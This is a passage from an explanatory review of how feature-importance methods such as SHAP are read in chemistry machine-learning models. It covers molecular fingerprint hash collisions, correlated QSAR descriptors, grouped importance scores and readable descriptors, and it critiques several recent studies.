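For the most accurate aluminium model, there is a simpler way to recover some of the lost meaning. If a linear model uses averaged features, then

prediction = constant + the sum, over features, of weight × (average of the feature over atoms)

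= the average, over atoms, of [constant + the sum, over features, of weight × (the atom's own feature)].

An analyst who has kept the original table can therefore calculate each atom's contribution and colour the atoms by it. The colours would distinguish the boundary with slight strain throughout from the one with a few misplaced atoms. They would show which atoms the predicted energy comes from, but not why those atoms have high energy. The individual contributions are also less certain than the total, because the model was trained only on total energies.

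Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, used location in this way for a film of lead titanate, a material with regions of different electric polarization. A neural network compressed small patches of a microscope image into ten abstract variables and a rotation angle. The researchers scored these variables with SHAP and mapped them back onto the image. When the model predicted the film's voltage bias, the highest-scoring variables changed slowly across the image and appeared to follow the direction of polarization. That fits the known effect of built-in electric fields. For two of the other three properties, the scores were spread over many variables and had no similarly clear interpretation.

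Researchers can also translate abstract features into chemical terms. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026) reports that the internal variables of models trained to simulate atoms can predict properties of chemical bonds. The variables therefore contain information about bonding. To find out whether a particular prediction depends on that information, a researcher would have to change the bonding and see whether the prediction changes.

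## Molecular fingerprints in drug and odour models

Drug chemists often describe a molecule by the fragments it contains, which are much easier to picture than SOAP features. But the usual method maps these fragments to a short row of numbered positions, so one position can stand for several fragments. Fragments that overlap in the molecule also tend to appear together.

### From a molecule to a row of bits

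A molecular fingerprint is a row of zeros and ones. Each position, called a bit, records whether the molecule has a certain feature. Circular fingerprints, also known as Morgan or extended-connectivity fingerprints, use ideas that *Sort & Slice* (2024) traces to a 1965 paper by Morgan. *Evaluating parameters for ligand-based modeling with random forest on sparse data sets* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

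1. Give every atom except hydrogen a whole number that encodes basic facts about it, such as its number of neighbours.
2. Combine each atom's number with those of its neighbours. The result represents a larger fragment centred on that atom.
3. Repeat up to a chosen radius, counted in bonds.
4. Convert all the numbers into positions in a row of fixed length, often 2,048 bits, and set those bits to 1.

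Ethanol's heavy atoms form a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, so the first step produces three numbers. The next round adds three more, for the end carbon with its neighbour, the middle carbon with both neighbours, and the oxygen with its neighbour. Another round would only produce the whole molecule again, so ethanol has six fragments.

The numbers in the first three steps come from a range of about 4 billion, so two fragments rarely get the same one. Most collisions, where different fragments land on the same bit, come from the last step, called folding. A common rule divides each number by the length of the row and uses the remainder as the position. With 2,048 bits, about 2 million possible numbers lead to each position. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* (2024) points out that collisions are unavoidable if there are more fragments than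 bits, which is nearly always the case at the usual lengths.

*Hash Collisions in Molecular Fingerprints* (2025) counted hash collisions in 10,000 random pairs of molecules. If folding scatters k fragments at random over L bits, the average number of fragment pairs that share a bit is k(k − 1) ÷ 2L. The last column of the table uses k = 70, which fits the counts fairly well.

| Fingerprint length | Collisions per pair of molecules | Expected by chance with 70 fragments |
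|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.87 | 4.7 |
| 1,024 | 2.43 | 2.4 |
| 2,048 | 1.41 | 1.2 |
| 4,096 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

These counts understate the problem for importance scores, because a score describes a bit across a whole dataset, which contains far more fragments than two molecules do. *Virtual-screening workflow tutorials and prospective results from the Teach-Discover-Treat competition 2014* lists 2,351,460 fragments in its training compounds for a malaria project. Folding them into 2,048 bits would assign an average of more than 1,100 fragments to each bit. That list includes fragments of every size, whereas most fingerprints stop at a radius of two or three bonds, so far fewer fragments usually share a bit.

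Suppose one bit stands for both fragment A, which raises a drug's potency by 1 unit, and fragment B, which has no effect. If the fragments are equally common and never occur together, and no other bit distinguishes them, a model can do no better than add 0.5 for either. SHAP values would correctly show that the bit raises the prediction for a molecule containing only B, but a chemist who looked up the fragment in that molecule would wrongly conclude that B raises potency.

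### Fragments inside fragments

Bits would be correlated even without collisions, because a molecule that contains a large fragment also contains the smaller ones inside it. If every sulphur atom in a dataset belongs to the same chemical group, the fragments for the sulphur alone and for the sulphur with its neighbours occur in exactly the same molecules, so one of them is redundant.

The malaria project avoided folding and gave every fragment its own column. When several fragments were present in exactly the same compounds, the researchers kept only one of them, which left 1,265,410 columns. This removed 46 percent of the columns and made no difference to accuracy. But which fragment was kept is partly arbitrary. It could be the sulphur atom alone or most of the group around it.

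### Bit numbers for an oestrogen receptor

In *Cracking ERα Y537S Resistance*, Alruwetei (2026) searched for drugs against a mutant oestrogen receptor that makes some breast cancers resistant to hormone therapy. The dataset described about 3,353 compounds by their fingerprints. A random forest separated active from inactive compounds with an AUC of 0.95, and Alruwetei ranked the fingerprint bits by SHAP values and by the forest's impurity importance.

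| Ranking | Leading bits |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 1239, 1313, 381, 650 |
| Impurity importance | 1607, 1422, 1152, 1028, 1482 |
| Important in both | 378, 650 |

Bits 378 and 314 generally lowered the predicted potency, while the four bits ranked highest by SHAP raised it. Impurity importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction, so it can't confirm either effect.

A chemist can't use these numbers alone. Alruwetei used two programs that can each compute several kinds of fingerprint, but doesn't say which kind produced the bits. A fragment's bit number also depends on the fingerprint's length. Under the remainder rule, a fragment at bit 1239 of a 2,048-bit fingerprint would move to bit 215 of a 1,024-bit one and share it with any fragment already there. Alruwetei recommends mapping the bits back to fragments but doesn't report doing so.

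Alruwetei also infers that bits 378 and 650 probably represent "non-redundant, strong structural determinants of potency", because both methods rated them highly. As in the crystal study, this agreement is weak evidence, because both scores presumably describe the same forest. Retraining the forest without bit 650 would show whether that bit is redundant.

### A stable ranking from an unchanged model

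Potency models can also use calculated descriptors of the whole molecule instead of fragment bits. Kaya and Emre (2026), in *Development of an Interpretable QSAR Model for Predicting Coagulation Factor XIIa Inhibitors*, predicted how strongly 424 compounds block factor XIIa, an enzyme involved in blood clotting. They cut 1,613 descriptors to 583, partly by deleting one from each pair correlated above 0.95. They trained boosted trees on 339 compounds and tested them on the other 85, which had different core structures. R² was 0.76 on this test and averaged 0.69 over 50 other splits of the compounds, ranging from 0.26 to 0.88.

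Many descriptors were still strongly correlated after near-duplicates were deleted. Among the 20 descriptors with the highest average absolute SHAP values, 29 of the 190 pairs had correlations of at least 0.80 in absolute value, and seven of those reached 0.90. Two of the leading descriptors were ATSC6c and AATSC6c. ATSC6c takes each pair of atoms six bonds apart, multiplies their charges relative to the molecule's average charge, and adds up the products. AATSC6c averages the same products. Neither corresponds to a change that a chemist could easily make to a molecule.

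Kaya and Emre compared the SHAP ranking on the training compounds with the ranking on the 85 test compounds and found a rank correlation of 0.99. This is weak confirmation of the ranking, because both rankings came from the same trained model, which should give similar average scores for two similar sets of molecules.

They also drew 100 random resamples of the training compounds, with replacement, and compared each resulting ranking with the original. The average rank correlation was only 0.51, and the top 20 lists shared an average of 54 percent of their descriptors. The paper doesn't state that they retrained the model on each resample, but they almost certainly did, because with a fixed model, resampling the training compounds would probably not have changed the ranking more than switching to entirely new compounds did. Some of the instability arises because each resample contains only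 about 214 different compounds and therefore less information than the full training set. A second model, which classified compounds as active or inactive, had a slightly lower average correlation of 0.43.

Even a correlation of 0.99 between two separately trained models wouldn't establish how the drugs work. Medicinal chemists often make new compounds by varying one that already works. Suppose a chlorine atom in the original drug fits a pocket in the enzyme, and the chemists kept a certain linker beside it because the linker made synthesis easier. If nearly all the potent compounds have both, every retrained model might give the linker a high score. To separate their effects, a chemist would have to make some compounds with the linker but not the chlorine, and others with the chlorine but not the linker, and measure their potency. Kaya and Emre warn against treating their leading descriptors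 as causes.

### The most accurate fingerprint was unreadable

*Optimizing skin sensitization prediction across activity cliffs* (Ukaegbu, Kopańska and colleagues, 2026) used 1,174 chemicals to compare five fingerprints for predicting whether a chemical causes skin allergies. The models were also given physical properties and warnings about reactive chemical groups. A random forest using the Avalon fingerprint was the most accurate, classifying 81 percent of test chemicals correctly.

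They then used SHAP to find the fragments behind the predictions, but had to leave Avalon out. RDKit, the software they used, can't map Avalon's bits back to fragments. The fragment analysis therefore describes the four less accurate models. (The paper's methods section gives Avalon's length as 1,024 bits and one of its tables gives 512, so even a bit number would be ambiguous.)

In ten-fold cross-validation, Avalon's accuracy was 74 percent, and the other fingerprints scored at least 70. One of those was MACCS, a list of 166 predefined yes-or-no questions about a molecule's structure, which a chemist can look up. For a regulator who has to justify a decision, MACCS may be the better choice because its features are easier to interpret and its accuracy is at most 4 percentage points lower.

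Even with readable bits, it remained unclear which fragments matter. Rings and similar structures made up 21 percent of the leading features for the Morgan fingerprint, 6 percent for PubChem's fingerprint and none for MACCS or atom pairs, a fingerprint that records pairs of atoms and the distance between them. Ukaegbu and colleagues attribute the low figures to how the fingerprints encode rings, and argue that rings must be relevant because nearly half of the chemicals contain them. But a structure can be common without causing allergies. MACCS also includes keys for aromatic rings, so the absence of rings from its top features needs another explanation.

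The researchers emphasize nitrogen-containing groups, which appeared in 34 percent of the leading features, and note that several of the groups they found fit known allergy mechanisms. Their table also shows plain hydrocarbon fragments in 56 percent of the leading features. These fragments are much less reactive, so they may reflect another property, such as a molecule's size or how easily it passes through skin. Selecting the fragments that fit a known mechanism makes an explanation look more successful than it is.

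### Adding up scores within groups

Fichtelmann and Westermayr (2026), in *Machine learning for smell*, dealt with correlated descriptors by scoring them in groups. They predicted whether each of 2,393 molecules has no odour or a low, medium or high odour strength. None of their four most accurate models differed significantly from the others, so they chose RDKit's 217 descriptors for their readability. An average of three models trained on these descriptors classified 72 percent of the test molecules correctly. They explained it in four steps:

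1. Compute a SHAP value for every descriptor and test molecule, filling in missing values from the training set.
2. Calculate the correlations between the descriptors.
3. Merge similar descriptors into groups, using a correlation threshold of 0.75.
4. Add up the absolute SHAP values within each group.

They chose the threshold with the silhouette score, which compares each descriptor's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are clearly separated, and 0 means they overlap. The best score was 0.33, at a threshold of 0.75, so the groups are still not clearly separated. This threshold produced 131 groups, at least 45 of which must contain a single descriptor.

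Descriptors of polarity (such as the number of atoms that can form hydrogen bonds), weight and shape scored highest. This makes physical sense, because a molecule must evaporate and pass through the mucus in the nose before anyone can smell it. Fichtelmann and Westermayr also note that the same properties dominate the first two principal components of the descriptors, but this adds little support, because principal components depend only on how the descriptors vary, not on odour strength.

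The fourth step can exaggerate a group's importance. For the model 10x₁ − 9x₂, with two identical thermometers both reading 2 above average, the marginal SHAP values were 20 and −18. Adding their absolute values gives 38, but the pair moves the prediction by only 2. Adding the signed values before taking the absolute value avoids this, as it would for the two cancelling features in the band-gap model.

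A third option is to treat the group as one player, as the Owen value does when it divides the total among groups. The result can differ from the sum of the signed scores, as it does in the earlier example with features A and B and a copy of B called C, where the conditional scores were 3 for A and 2.5 each for B and C.

| Group | Sum of absolute scores | Sum of signed scores | Group as one player |
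|---|---|---|---|
| Two thermometers in the model 10x₁ − 9x₂ (marginal) | 38 | 2 | 2 |
| B and its copy C (conditional) | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

B and C score 5 together because at least one of two separate players is more likely to join before A than a single player is. Nine identical columns in place of B and C would raise the combined score to 5.7. If the nine columns were counted as one player, they would still score 4.5, the same as B without any copies.

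Fichtelmann and Westermayr considered conditional SHAP values but judged them infeasible with this many descriptors. Even with groups as players, there would be about 3 × 10³⁹ sets to consider. However, an analyst could treat groups as players without using conditional values, by taking a random sample of the sets and filling in all the missing members of a group from the same training molecule. This would avoid some impossible inputs, such as a large molecule's weight paired with a small molecule's atom count. Because groups can be correlated with each other, other inputs could still describe molecules that can't exist.

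### Descriptors designed for reading

Grouping makes scores easier to read after training. Another approach is to choose readable features from the start. *An interpretable molecular descriptor for machine learning predictions in atmospheric science* (Lind, Sandström and Rinke, 2025) introduces ATMOMACCS, a descriptor designed for the molecules that form airborne particles. These molecules often contain many oxygen atoms in arrangements that MACCS doesn't cover.

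ATMOMACCS combines the MACCS keys with chemical groups from SIMPOL, a method that estimates a compound's vapour pressure by adding a contribution for each group. The recommended version has 204 features and records the number of times each pattern occurs, rather than just its presence. Lind and colleagues compared it with a topological fingerprint, which breaks a molecule into paths of connected atoms and folds them into bits. The table gives average errors on test molecules.

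| Predicted property | Topological fingerprint | ATMOMACCS |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour pressure, smaller dataset (log₁₀ units) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Vapour pressure, 31,637 molecules (log₁₀ units) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Heat of vaporization (kJ/mol) | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Glass transition temperature (K) | 23.5 | 17.3 |

The last figure comes from a version that encodes the counts as yes-or-no bits, which did slightly better on this property. Readable features therefore improved accuracy here. The advantage may depend on the subject, since the designers already knew which chemical groups matter for vapour pressure. They did not compare ATMOMACCS with a circular fingerprint, and the vapour pressures came from calculations rather than measurements.

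The number of carbon atoms had the highest SHAP value for vapour pressure in both datasets, which makes chemical sense because larger molecules generally evaporate less easily. But features that are easy to interpret can still be redundant. Adding the number of oxygen atoms lowered the error by less than 0.01 log units on the larger dataset, probably because other features already recorded most of the oxygen. Yet oxygen-related features received roughly 5 to 15 percent of the total SHAP importance across the properties. Similarly, some bonding features ranked high in materials models without clearly improving them.

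A more specialized descriptor can be even easier to act on. Fenogli, Grimaud and Vuilleumier (2025), in *Constructing and explaining machine learning models for chemistry*, predicted how strongly boron compounds bind fluoride. They described each compound by the groups attached at particular positions on its rings, including how strongly each group pulls electrons. The average error was about 6 kJ/mol, compared with more than 10 for Morgan fingerprints. A chemist can use such a model to choose which group to swap. But the descriptor applies to only one molecular framework at a time, because it doesn't describe the framework itself.

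In *Interpretable QSPR Modeling using Recursive Feature Machines and Multi-scale Fingerprints*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a fingerprint for predicting solubility in which each fragment bit matches exactly one fragment. When they removed fragments with similar meanings, accuracy didn't drop noticeably. They take this as evidence that their model can filter out redundant features. A simpler reading is that the deleted fragments were redundant, in which case many other models would have stayed accurate too.

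Other methods keep circular fragments but avoid folding. *Sort & Slice* counts how many training molecules contain each fragment and gives each of the most common ones its own bit. *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques* warned in 2024 that collisions make fingerprints harder to interpret. The abstract of *Collision-free morgan fingerprints* (2026) nonetheless calls the problem previously unrecognized, and reports that eliminating collisions "restores chemically valid SHAP attributions". Giving every fragment its own bit ensures that a chemist looks up the right fragment, but it doesn't determine how to divide credit between a fragment and the smaller ones inside it.

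### Checking scores against a known answer

An explanation that looks chemically sensible may still be wrong, and for a real drug nobody may know the right one. One test is to invent an outcome with a known cause, as Cickovic and Serafino did, and check whether the scores identify the right atoms.

Suppose a molecule is "toxic" exactly when it contains an aldehyde group, which is a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to hydrogen. Half of the molecules in a dataset have one, and in 90 percent of those it is attached to a benzene ring. Each molecule's fingerprint has one bit for the aldehyde's carbon and oxygen, and another for a larger fragment that adds three ring carbons. A model that uses only the first bit predicts toxicity perfectly. For a molecule with both fragments, the model predicts 1, while its average prediction is 0.5.

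The marginal version gives the whole difference of 0.5 to the aldehyde bit. The conditional version gives each bit 0.25, because any molecule with the larger fragment also contains an aldehyde. To colour the atoms, a chemist might divide each bit's score equally among the atoms in its fragment. Under the conditional version, the three ring carbons would receive 0.15 in total, or 30 percent of the credit, although the ring has no effect on the outcome.

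Marginal values would score better on this test, but only because the model had learned the right rule. If the model had learned to put some weight on the larger fragment, marginal values would correctly credit the ring too. A low score can therefore come from the model, the SHAP version or the way the chemist assigns credit to atoms. Testing the model on aldehydes that aren't attached to a ring would help identify the cause, since a model that relied on the ring would misclassify some of them.
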